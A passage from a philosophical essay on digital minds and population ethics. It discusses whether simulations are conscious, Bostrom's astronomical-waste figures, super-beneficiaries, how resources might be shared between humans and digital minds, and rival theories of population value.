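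Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who thinks metabolism matters for consciousness should say what it contributes. Metabolism is essential only if nothing else could make the same contribution, in which case digital emulations will feel nothing. The demand is fair, but it also applies to functionalists, who can't explain why organisation produces experience either. Seth's evidence shows that feelings in animals are closely tied to regulating a body, but not that feelings couldn't occur without one.

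### What a group of experts thought

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. Four reported no specific expertise. A digital mind here means a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for well-being at least roughly as great as a human's.

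| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% | 86% |
| Could a brain simulation have experiences? | 88% | 81% |
| Could a machine-learning system? | 70% | 65% |
| Will anyone ever create a digital mind? | 73% | 71% |
| By 2030? | 20% | 26% |
| By 2040? | 40% | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% | 49% |
| By 2100? | 65% | 63% |

Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to have experiences, but didn't expect one to be the first digital mind. Their median estimates were a 50 percent chance that the first would be a machine-learning system and a 15 percent chance that it would be a brain simulation. Assuming the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040, they expected digital minds to match the combined capacity for well-being of a billion humans within five years of its creation, and of a trillion within ten.

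Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, because they recruited largely through groups and networks that work on the subject. They mention a 2020 survey in which only 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, although no other view had more support. The 90 percent figure is good evidence that people who study digital minds take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence that they are right.

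### What doubt does to the totals

If simulations have a probability p of being conscious, and we accept the rest of Bostrom's 2014 estimate, the expected number of lives is p × 10^58. The survey's 88 percent for brain simulations gives about 9 × 10^57. A sceptic who allows only 1 percent still gets 10^56. The 73 percent for whether anyone will ever create a digital mind would be the wrong value for p, because it already includes the chance that a catastrophe comes first, which the argument counts separately.

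The sceptic's figure of 10^56 lives is a probability-weighted average of two possibilities. There could be 10^58 simulated lives if simulations of this kind can have experiences, and there are none if they can't. Without simulated lives, Bostrom's estimate for biological lives on planets throughout the reachable universe was 10^35, which is still 10^24 times the number of people who have ever lived. Simulated lives make up most of the expected total unless their probability of being conscious is below about one in 10^23.

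If experience requires a living body, the estimate of 10^35 lives may be too low, because it includes only people living on planets. If people filled habitats around every star as densely as in Newberry's Solar System scenario, the same 10^20 stars could support roughly 6 × 10^47 lives.

Integrated information theory (IIT) rules out consciousness in conventional computers but allows it in artificial brains. If such a brain ran on 20 watts, as ours do, a star like the Sun could power about 2 × 10^25 of them, which is twice Bostrom's 2003 figure for simulated minds. Over the lifetimes of 10^20 such stars, that would come to about 6 × 10^53 lives.

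If everyone moved into computers and the emulations turned out to feel nothing, civilisation would lose its biological lives as well as the simulated lives it had hoped to gain, and the emulations would still report that all was well.

### Running the same mind twice

Suppose simulations have experiences, and a computer runs one happy life from beginning to end. A second computer then runs the same program with the same inputs. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that there are now two experiences and "Unification" for the view that there is still only one. He asks only how much experience there is, not whether there would be one person or two.

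Bostrom also gives an ethical argument for Duplication. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no suffering, and torturing someone does no additional harm if a brain in exactly the same state exists somewhere else. Bostrom finds this hard to believe. He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing we do causes any pain or pleasure that wouldn't exist anyway.

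Bruno (2008), in a mailing list post, called this "wishful thinking". The objection has some merit, since a view can have terrible implications for ethics and still be true. Duplication also doesn't fully solve the problem for ethics in an infinite universe, because adding one more pain to infinitely many leaves the number infinite.

Bostrom's argument from evidence is harder to dismiss. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 kelvin through faulty instruments or hallucination. We trust our reading because observers who get the right answer vastly outnumber those who get a wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, as Unification holds, then each possible experience of reading 2.7 exists once, and so does each possible experience of reading 3.1. Correct readings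 are then no longer in the majority, and our measurement is no longer evidence of the true temperature. Someone who accepts Unification needs another explanation of how we learn from observation.

Under unification, whether your brain produces experience would also depend on the brains of distant strangers. Your brain might produce experience for two minutes this evening, while its states were unique, then stop because it had entered a series of states that a brain in another galaxy went through a million years ago.

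Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table exchanging matter piece by piece until they had swapped places, and thought that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that there were two streams of experience throughout, whichever brain you were. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed that two independent runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal.

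### Fractions of an experience

If two computers running the same program produce two experiences, a computer that is split in two must start producing the second at some point. Bostrom imagines a machine made of copper wires that runs a mind and its virtual world. He draws an imaginary line down the middle of every wire and component, then slides a thin sheet of insulation along the line, and finally pulls the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program.

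The second experience must begin when insulation is inserted between the two halves of each wire, because neither drawing an imaginary line between the halves nor moving them once they are insulated can create a mind. The insulation makes each half respond independently to its own inputs, whereas before, a blockage in one half would have sent current around through the other. A civilisation therefore can't double its population of simulated minds just by making its wires twice as thick.

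One could also insulate the machine one component at a time. If the two halves rejoin after every elementary step, Bostrom sees no additional experience, because a single step is far too simple to support one. As the halves stay separate for longer stretches, parts of a second experience appear, and eventually all of it. This could matter to engineers who run each mind on three processors and compare the results, so that a fault in one does no harm. The processors would support one experience between them if they compared results after every step, but probably three if they compared once an hour.

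Bostrom then considers a computer with unreliable parts. Each logic gate might follow its rule only 99 percent of the time, but by extraordinary luck, one run goes exactly as it would have on a reliable machine. He then imagines gates that are less and less reliable, with the same perfect luck, until their outputs are completely random and the machine is no longer running the program but producing noise that happens to match it. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience would stop at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that its quantity falls gradually. A machine might produce 0.85 of an experience, with every feeling unchanged in character. If the quantity of a pain falls to 0.3, there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person suffers it instead of two.

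One could say instead that there is no definite answer to whether the machine runs the program. Bostrom would then treat fractional experiences as a more precise way of speaking. But Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* describes a principle that gives equal moral weight to any two versions of your brain if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. The subject of 0.3 of a pain can't tell it from a whole one, so on this principle the two would matter equally.

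Lucky runs would almost never happen. For a mind that needs 10^18 operations per second, the odds against a single faultless second with gates that work 99 percent of the time are a one followed by about four quadrillion zeros. Fractional experience matters more as an objection to Chalmers's fading argument. If Joe's experience could decline in quantity while keeping its character, the red would stay bright and he would never be mistaken about it. Bostrom concludes that this undercuts the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. But experience declines in Bostrom's example because the parts become unreliable, and the chips in Joe's head work perfectly. A critic of Chalmers would have to explain why reliable silicon should produce less experience.

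### If identical experiences count only once

Under Duplication, a civilisation could run the same excellent life 10^58 times and every run would count, whereas under Unification all those runs together would be worth one life.

A civilisation that believed in Unification could avoid this by making the lives different. A 193-bit label is enough to distinguish each of 10^58 lives, and Bostrom estimates that a person's senses can deliver up to 100 million bits every second. There are therefore more than enough possible lives, but small differences between them might not be enough. If experiences merge moment by moment, two lives that diverge only at the end share everything before that. For example, a trillion century-long lives might be identical until a last afternoon of five hours. They count as a trillion lives on Duplication, but on Unification they contain only as much experience as about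 6 million lives, because everything before the last afternoon counts once.

If the universe is infinite and Unification is true, every life, biological or simulated, that a delay could prevent would already be taking place somewhere else, so no astronomical waste would be possible.

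## The space of possible minds and well-being per unit of resource

Bostrom's figure of 10^58 is a number of human-like lives, each assumed to need about as much computing as a person's and to have about as much well-being. A civilisation able to program minds could also design ones unlike ours, which might get far more or far less well-being than we do from the same amount of computing.

### How little of the space biology fills

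The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the space of possible minds" in a 1984 paper. Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds* that Sloman thought this space had many discontinuities, and rejected both a sharp line between things with and without minds and a smooth scale from less mind to more. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and explain those abilities by how each mind works. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial intelligence that someone might build.

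Bostrom argued in *Transhumanist Values* that human ways of living and feeling are a tiny part of what the laws of physics permit, and that the rest may include extremely valuable ones. We might be unable to imagine them, much as a chimpanzee can't grasp what philosophy or ambition is like for us. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make a similar claim about artificial intelligence in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, writing that biological minds occupy "a small corner" of the space of minds that people could eventually create.

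If designed minds get m times as much well-being from each operation as simulated humans do, the reachable universe could hold the equivalent of m × 10^58 human lives. The multiplier would be zero if the designed minds felt nothing and negative if they mostly suffered, but Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to think it could be very large.

### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice we make than we lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that we give the monster everything, and Nozick took this as an objection to the theory.

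Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build "utility monsters", but they consider that name insulting and use two others. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. If a kilowatt-hour gives a person one unit of well-being, it might give a super-beneficiary a thousand. It might give a super-patient only one, but that unit would matter as much as many of ours. Super-patients are the more controversial idea, because some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status and nothing can have more. They therefore concentrate on super-beneficiaries, and describe nine ways to create them.

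Some of the nine depend on which theory of well-being is correct. On hedonistic theories, well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. On preference theories, it is getting what one wants. On objective-list theories, things such as knowledge and friendship make a life better in themselves, whatever the person feels about them.

| Path | Theory of well-being | Could it raise Bostrom's total? |
|---|---|---|
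| Fast reproduction | Almost any | No |
| Low cost of living | Almost any | No, the total already assumes cheap minds |
| Subjective speed | Almost any | No |
| More time spent in pleasure | Hedonistic | Yes |
| More intense pleasure | Hedonistic | Yes |
| Preferences that are easy to satisfy | Preference | Yes |
| Stronger preferences | Preference | Yes, if strengths are comparable |
| Objective goods and flourishing | Objective-list | Yes |
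| A better size of mind | Almost any | Yes |

### Numbers, cost and speed

Because software is easy to copy, a computer can start a fully educated digital mind as soon as hardware is available, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital populations could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do in centuries. Owners might also keep deleting older minds to make room for better ones, so many digital minds could die young despite having no natural limit on their lifespan.

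Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses a collective claim with an individual one. A trillion digital minds could produce most of the world's well-being even if each used resources less efficiently than a human does, so their numbers are no evidence that any of them is a super-beneficiary. The objection is correct, because a civilisation would reach 10^58 lives by copying minds, which doesn't make any of those lives better. Mathers allows, though, that Shulman and Bostrom may simply have put the passage in the wrong part of their paper.

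Individuals who need fewer resources to live can produce more well-being per unit of resource. Digital minds would need no housing or transport, and wouldn't suffer from pollution or disease. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Mathers points out that their main support for this is that computer hardware keeps getting cheaper. On current chips, a mind that needed 10^18 operations per second would use a hundred times as much power as an average American uses for everything. Digital minds would use less energy than humans only if hardware improved greatly or a mind needed much less computing than that.

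Digital minds could also be much faster than human minds. Processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live 80,000 subjective years in an 80-year human lifetime. At a million times, a subjective century would take 53 minutes.

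Running a digital mind faster lets one individual benefit from enormous wealth, although it doesn't add to the subjective years that a civilisation gets from 10^85 operations. A digital billionaire could buy a thousand extra subjective years of life this decade, which a human billionaire can't do. Since the benefit can go to someone who already exists, it counts even on person-affecting views.

All of this assumes that subjective time is the right measure. Bostrom and Shulman, in their later list of propositions, state that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts that felt duration matters in itself. According to one of the theories he examines, an event feels longer when more conscious thoughts occur during it. But a headache doesn't seem any worse merely because the sufferer is thinking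 quickly.

If only clock time matters, a mind in steady bliss gains no more from a year by running a thousand times faster, though it uses a thousand times the computing. A civilisation would then do best to run its minds as slowly as it could. At a thousandth of human speed, a century of experience would take 100,000 years and be worth a thousand times as much as at human speed. Mogensen doesn't draw this conclusion, and many people will see it as a reason to reject the premise. One commenter on Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, notes that slowing a processor only lengthens the pauses between its steps, and argues that these pauses matter no more than a period of unconsciousness.

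In response to a similar argument, Mogensen argues that two experiences can match at every instant and still differ in value. One can pair each instant of a continuous one-second pain with an instant of a two-second pain, but the longer pain is surely worse. This response is less convincing for a digital computer, which goes through a definite number of steps however fast it runs.

### Pleasure beyond the human range

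Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, boredom and tolerance weaken repeated pleasures, and only a few people can enjoy high status. Pleasure and pain evolved because they motivated behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it made them happy. Engineers could design simulated minds without these limits. They could also change humans in similar ways, but Shulman and Bostrom think this would be harder, because it might require brain surgery or complicated drugs, and a drastic change might mean someone was no longer the same person.

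The gain from creating happier minds depends on how happy people are now. Suppose that experiences range from −10 to +10 and that an ordinary life averages +2. A mind that stayed at +9 would have 4.5 times as much well-being per year as an ordinary person. This would raise Bostrom's total from 10^58 to 4.5 × 10^58, a small change by the standards of these estimates. The multiplier is large only if ordinary lives average close to zero or if the scale can extend past +10.

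Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution had reason to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, if the strength of a feeling reflects how hard it is worth trying to seek or avoid something. A few moments in a fire can kill an animal, ending its chance to have any more offspring. No meal or sexual encounter matters as much per second, since starving takes weeks and most matings produce no young.

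They give no figures, but invented ones show how unequal the stakes could be. Suppose someone can expect two more children, and ten seconds in a fire would kill them. A second in the fire loses them 0.2 expected children. If starvation takes three weeks, or 63 meals of 20 minutes each, a second of eating gains them about 0.000026 expected children, less than a 7,000th as much. Pain needn't be 7,000 times as intense as pleasure, because a much smaller difference might be enough to make people jump out of a fire. But the imbalance comes from the dangers our ancestors faced, and the designers of an artificial mind could make its pleasures as rewarding as our worst agonies are unpleasant.

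Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, had earlier imagined computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per joule, which he called "hedonium". For a hedonist, even a modest amount of hedonium would outweigh all human and animal life, as well as efficient computers built for other purposes. By default, he expected that a computer could produce pleasure as efficiently as pain. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an organism has far more ways to go wrong than to go right, and that pain is much easier to induce than pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to bodily damage, but designers needn't do the same.

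This reply assumes that intense pleasure is the opposite of intense pain. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Magnus Vinding (2022), writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, points out that if we mostly act to relieve needs, there may be nothing better than being perfectly content. The best possible mind would then have no unmet needs, and a hedonist could hope for higher average happiness but not for bliss beyond anything humans know.

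Mathers has a more practical worry. Boredom is part of what makes us move from one good thing to another, so a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and do nothing else. Such a mind could still be a super-beneficiary on a hedonistic theory, but it would have a poor life on an objective-list theory that values a balance of different goods.

### Preferences and achievements

Under preference theories, creating well-being could take even fewer resources. Engineers could design a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, or wants someone to press a red button once. If satisfying any preference counts, making that mind's life go well takes almost no resources.

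Many philosophers think that satisfying some preferences doesn't contribute to well-being. A standard example is a person obsessed with counting blades of grass, who seems to gain little by succeeding. Stricter theories might require that the mind endorse its own desires, or feel joy when it satisfies them. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could meet these conditions too. Designers could also give them ordinary human desires, such as love, knowledge and companionship, and satisfy those desires in a virtual world. Satisfying such minds would still take few resources, but their lives would be much more like human lives, so their advantage over Bostrom's simulated people in well-being per unit of resource would be smaller.

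A digital mind might have more of the goods that objective-list theories count towards well-being than humans do. It might start life with perfect moral motivation and never do anything wrong, whereas every adult human has done something wrong. It might keep up more and deeper friendships for thousands of years, or pursue extremely elaborate projects without losing interest. Mathers criticises Shulman and Bostrom for not discussing whether a mind that maximised one of these goods would have room for the others. It is also unclear how much better a life becomes as such goods accumulate. For example, someone with a hundred close friends may not be ten times better off than someone with ten.

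### The best size for a mind

Bostrom's estimate is based on minds roughly the size of a human brain. A civilisation could instead use the same computers to run a larger number of simpler minds, or a few enormous ones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the best choice depends on whether well-being grows faster or more slowly than the computing resources required as minds get bigger.

A simple formula makes this precise. Let a mind that uses C operations per second have well-being proportional to C^a, where a is a fixed number. A computer that performs B operations per second can run B/C minds of this size, so the total is proportional to

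(B/C) × C^a = B × C^(a−1).

If a is less than 1, the total grows as the minds shrink, and the best use of the computer is to run the smallest minds that can have any well-being. If a is greater than 1, the total grows with the size of each mind, and one giant mind is best. If a is exactly 1, size makes no difference.

| Exponent a | Human-sized minds | A million times smaller | A million times larger |
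|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The table shows total well-being from the same computer, relative to running human-sized minds. With an exponent of 0.5, each of the smaller minds has a thousandth of a human's well-being, but there are a million times as many of them, so the total rises from the equivalent of 10^58 human lives to 10^61. An exponent of 1.5 favors larger minds by the same factor, and no exponent in this formula makes human size the best choice.

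A human-sized mind could produce the most well-being per unit of computation if minds had a fixed overhead. Suppose that a mind must perform C₀ operations per second before it can feel anything, and that its well-being is proportional to (C − C₀)^a, where C is its total operations per second and a is below 1. The best size is then C₀/(1 − a). If a is 0.5, a human mind is the best size only if the overhead is half of everything a human brain does. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a human, so on this assumption it would almost certainly feel nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that mice can suffer.

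Shulman and Bostrom likewise think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human size were best, though they note it might seem more natural if the concept of well-being is based on human experience. They add that even if human size were best, the human brain might not be the best design. Much of our cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as conscious as anyone else.

The formula also has uncomfortable implications for animals. By a common rough estimate, 10^19 insects are alive, more than a billion for every person. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, and well-being grew with the square root of the number of neurons, about 800 insects would have as much well-being as one human, and the total for all insects would be more than a million times the total for humans. If well-being were proportional to the number of neurons, the insect total would still be about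 two thousand times the human total. Humans would have more well-being in total only if the exponent were above about 1.6, or if insects feel nothing.

*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) argues that utilitarians should accept such implications in theory, but may be able to avoid some of them in practice. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three books on the moral claims of animals and machines. It finds that each leads the reader towards giving humanity much lower priority and then pulls back, perhaps without good reason. Others will conclude that the formula must be wrong, or that it must be a mistake to add up well-being across such different creatures.

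### Comparing minds that have little in common

Every multiplier so far relies on a common scale, which no one has shown how to construct. Economists can represent a person's choices by assigning a number to each outcome, but multiplying all the numbers by a thousand wouldn't change any prediction about what the person will choose. The numbers therefore measure how strong a desire is relative to the same person's other desires, but not relative to someone else's.

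One remedy is to give everyone's preferences equal influence, but Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person. Another remedy is to weight each party by its bargaining power. They find this uncomfortably close to "might makes right", and it does not help anyone who wants to protect the weak.

Pleasure raises the same problem. Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman's post on hedonium, asks whether a computer could produce more units of fear or of pride from each joule. The question has no answer until someone defines a unit of each, and he thinks the same may be true of pleasure and pain. Some philosophers define a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice. Knutsson replies that engineers might build a machine that registers huge numbers of tiny differences without feeling anything very strongly.

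Mathers suspects that every conscious mind has the same maximum intensity of pleasure. If so, engineers can't build a mind that feels more intense pleasure than we can. But super-beneficiaries may then be easier to create, because the simplest mind capable of pleasure could reach the same peak as a human with a tiny fraction of the resources.

A commenter on Mathers's post suggests comparing minds through a chain of small changes. Engineers could copy a human brain and make its pleasure circuits slightly more sensitive at each step, which would give some reason to think that its pleasures were growing more intense. This might work for minds descended from ours, though the commenter doubts it would show how much more intense the pleasures had become. It would be much less useful for comparing a human with a mind built on entirely different principles. Shulman and Bostrom's case is therefore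 stronger for modified human minds than for stranger minds, which might have the largest multipliers.

### Dividing resources with super-beneficiaries

Nozick aimed his example at utilitarians, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that most other people face a version of the problem. If a government pays everyone the same basic income and digital minds can copy themselves cheaply, the equal share will soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spends its money to sustain as much life as possible, it will fund a year for a digital mind before a day for a human. One person, one vote would also give political control to whoever could make the most copies.

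Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else, so a government could pay humans more because they need more. This answers the objection about fairness, but there still wouldn't be enough money for an unlimited number of claimants, so a government would probably have to restrict copying as well. Shulman and Bostrom note that we would surely restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes.

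In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong tries to show that replacing humanity would be bad even if nothing matters except well-being. Suppose the resources for one human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Replacing the human would multiply the well-being those resources support by a thousand. Replacement still comes out better if the badly off get extra weight. For example, if a life's value is the square root of its well-being, each replacement multiplies the value by a hundred.

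Hong proposes applying the extra weight to groups instead of individuals. Let humans receive a share x of all resources and super-beneficiaries a share y, which they use k times as efficiently. If the value of a group's well-being is its square root, the value of the world is

√x + √(k × y).

Total value is greatest when super-beneficiaries get k times as many resources as humans. If k is 1,000, humans should get about 0.1 percent of resources, and if k is 10,000, about 0.01 percent. If value instead grows with the logarithm of each group's well-being, each group should get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

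The result ranges from 0.01 to 50 percent depending on the formula, and nothing in the theory settles which formula to use. The result also depends on how we divide beings into groups. Under the square-root rule, splitting one group of 1,000 units into two groups of 500 would raise the total value from about 32 to 45, although nobody is better off. Hong avoids this by holding that worlds containing different groups can't be ranked. A world with only humans is then neither better nor worse than one with humans and super-beneficiaries, so we can use Hong's theory to decide how to share with super-beneficiaries once they exist, but not whether to create them.

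Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that doesn't require agreement on a theory of value. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. On the total view, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as the second. They think the third option may also be over 90 percent as good as the first by ordinary human standards.

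Mathers complains that the figure of 90 percent is unexplained, but Ord's figure of 4 × 10^46 watts for the starlight in the affectable universe helps show where it could come from. A share of 0.01 percent would give each of today's 8 billion people about 5 × 10^32 watts, more than the output of a million Suns. Suppose that every tenfold increase in energy improves human life by the same amount. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so taking everything would mean about 33 such improvements, and taking 0.01 percent would mean about 29, or 88 percent as many. If the benefits level off sooner, the smaller share compares even better. If humans could keep turning energy into well-being at a constant rate, the smaller share would be only 0.01 percent as good as having everything. Mathers notes that Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people might find new, resource-intensive ways to live extremely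 well.

Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum shares, with less confidence in the more generous ones. Everyone should get at least a fantastically good life and at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, which on Ord's figure is still about 100,000 Suns. They also see a plausible case for giving existing humanity as much as 10 percent. They point out that on the total view, it doesn't matter where or when well-being occurs, so the resources allotted to that view could lie mostly in distant galaxies and the far future, leaving nearby resources to people who want them now.

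Making such an agreement last is harder. Humans would soon be a tiny and slow-moving minority. Suppose a society has one major upheaval in every century its digital members experience, and those members live a thousand times faster than humans. A human who lives for 80 years would go through 800 upheavals. Even with a 99 percent chance of keeping their rights through each one, they would have only a 0.03 percent chance of keeping them through all 800.

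Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They also describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement, which both sides could inspect before trusting them. Inspection would fail if one side could hide a flaw from the other, and humans negotiating with far more capable minds would be at a serious disadvantage. Designing minds to consent to a small share each might also seem manipulative. Shulman and Bostrom reply that engineers have to give a new mind some preferences, and might as well choose ones that lead to a good outcome.

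*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, compares the human share to a terrarium. It argues that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee such a small reserve, and that utilitarians forced to choose would favour the AIs. The arithmetic partly supports this worry. On the total view, reserving 0.01 percent for humans is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by even one part in 10,000, for instance by preventing a conflict. But if protecting humans lowered that chance by the same amount, the total view would favour dropping the protection. The compromise would be safer if the people carrying it out also valued humanity's survival for its own sake.

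## Whether creating more happy lives is a gain

In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper on existential risk, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and nearly all of civilised history may still be to come.

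With 8 billion people alive, killing 99 percent means 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 80 million. If only those deaths matter, the majority is right, because the first loss is 99 times the second. Parfit also counts the people who would have been born later. Bostrom's figure for Earth alone is 10^16 future lives. If those are included, the step from 99 to 100 percent loses more than a million times as many lives as the step from peace to 99 percent. This assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If they had less than an even chance of doing so, the smaller war would already eliminate most of the expected future lives.

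In 2019, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to make a similar comparison. Most didn't find extinction uniquely bad. More did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and people generally did when extinction meant losing a utopia. So part of the disagreement comes from what people have in mind when they answer. But someone can think hard about the future and still deny that an empty one is a loss, since nobody would be there to miss anything. Calling unused starlight "waste" assumes that it is a loss.

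### The total view and its main cost

Bostrom's 2013 paper assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Total utilitarians accept this. A common argument for it begins with a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create that child, apparently because the life would be so bad for the child. If a bad life counts against creating someone, it is natural to think that a good life counts in favour.

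Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of 10^12. Two trillion people with a well-being of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 × 10^12, so the total view ranks the second world higher. A civilisation that ran simulated minds might face this choice. If the computing for one very happy mind could run a thousand barely happy ones, the civilisation could have 10^61 lives at 1 instead of 10^58 lives at 100. The total view would favour the barely happy lives because their total well-being would be ten times as high.

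The Repugnant Conclusion is harder to avoid than it looks. If we start with 100 people at a welfare level of 10 and add 100 people at 4, who harm nobody and whose lives are worth living, that doesn't seem to make things worse. If everyone then moves to 8, the total rises from 1,400 to 1,600, the average rises from 7 to 8, and the inequality disappears, which looks like an improvement. It follows that 200 people at 8 are better than 100 people at 10, and repeating these steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement arguing that a theory of population shouldn't be rejected just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

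### Which rival views keep the astronomical numbers

In several other theories, population size matters less or not at all. The table applies them to populations in which everyone has a well-being of 5. The last column compares Bostrom's 10^58 possible lives with the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived.

| View | Value of a population | 10 lives | 1,000 lives | 10^58 lives compared with 10^11 |
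|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of well-being | 50 | 5,000 | 10^47 times as good |
| Average | Average well-being | 5 | 5 | Equally good |
| Critical level of 2 | Sum of each life's well-being above 2 | 30 | 3,000 | 10^47 times as good |
| Critical level of 6 | Sum of each life's well-being minus 6 | −10 | −1,000 | 10^47 times as bad |
| Diminishing, no ceiling | Average times the square root of the number | 16 | 158 | 3 × 10^23 times as good |
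| Diminishing, with a ceiling | Each life counts 10 percent less than the one before | 33 | 50 | Equally good |
| Diversity alone | Each tenfold increase adds the same variety | 1 | 3 | 5 times as good |

On critical-level views, adding a life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some level above zero. These views avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion because lives at 1 no longer add anything. The possible losses are now astronomical as well as the possible gains. If the critical level is 2 and a civilisation fills the reachable universe with minds at 1.9, all of them glad to be alive, it makes the world worse by about 10^57 units.

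If each additional life adds less value than the last, Bostrom's conclusion still holds unless total value has a ceiling, in which case it depends on how high the ceiling is. In the table, value reaches the ceiling after a few dozen lives. If the ceiling came at 10^30 lives, the possible future would still be worth 10^19 times as much as everyone who has lived so far. Nobody has proposed a principled way to choose the ceiling. Diversity has a similar effect if it is the only thing of value, but any other values can still add up across lives.

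On the average view, a large future is valuable only if people in it are better off than people have been so far. Suppose the first 10^11 people have an average welfare of 5 and everyone later has a welfare of 8. After 10^13 more lives, the overall average is 7.97, which is 99 percent of the possible gain. The remaining lives, almost all of Bostrom's 10^58, can raise the average by only another 0.03.

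These views also have unwelcome implications. If 100 people each have a welfare of 10, adding one tormented person at −10 lowers the average to 9.8, while adding ten happy people at 7 lowers it to 9.7, so adding the tormented person is better on the average view. Critical-level views have the same problem. With a critical level of 2, adding one life at −10 reduces total value by 12, but adding twenty lives at 1 reduces it by 20, so adding the twenty lives is worse. On views with a ceiling, human extinction hardly matters if distant galaxies already hold enough happy beings. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny. An unwelcome implication is therefore weak evidence against any one of these theories unless a rival does better overall.

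### Neutrality about making happy people

Person-affecting views conflict more directly with the idea of waste. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the attitude in 1973 as "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This fits how most people think about having children. If a couple could have had a happy child but chose not to, few people believe that the couple did anything regrettable or that the child they might have had has lost out.

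The philosopher John Broome raised a problem for this neutrality. He compared having no child, having a child with a well-being of 3, and having the same child with a well-being of 6. If neutrality means that each birth is exactly as good as having no child, then the two births are equally good. But a well-being of 6 is better for the child than 3. Defenders can answer that the births are not equally as good as having no child, but impossible to rank against it. This is consistent, but it means that creating people can't be ranked against anything else on an ordinary scale, which makes trade-offs hard to settle.

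Parfit's non-identity problem is the best-known objection to person-affecting views. Suppose a government chooses between conserving natural resources and using them up. The policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after two centuries the people alive are entirely different from those the other policy would have produced. Conservation leads to a billion people with a welfare level of 8, while using up the resources leads to a different billion at 3. Nobody in the second group is worse off than they would have been, because under the other policy they wouldn't exist. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to object to using everything up.

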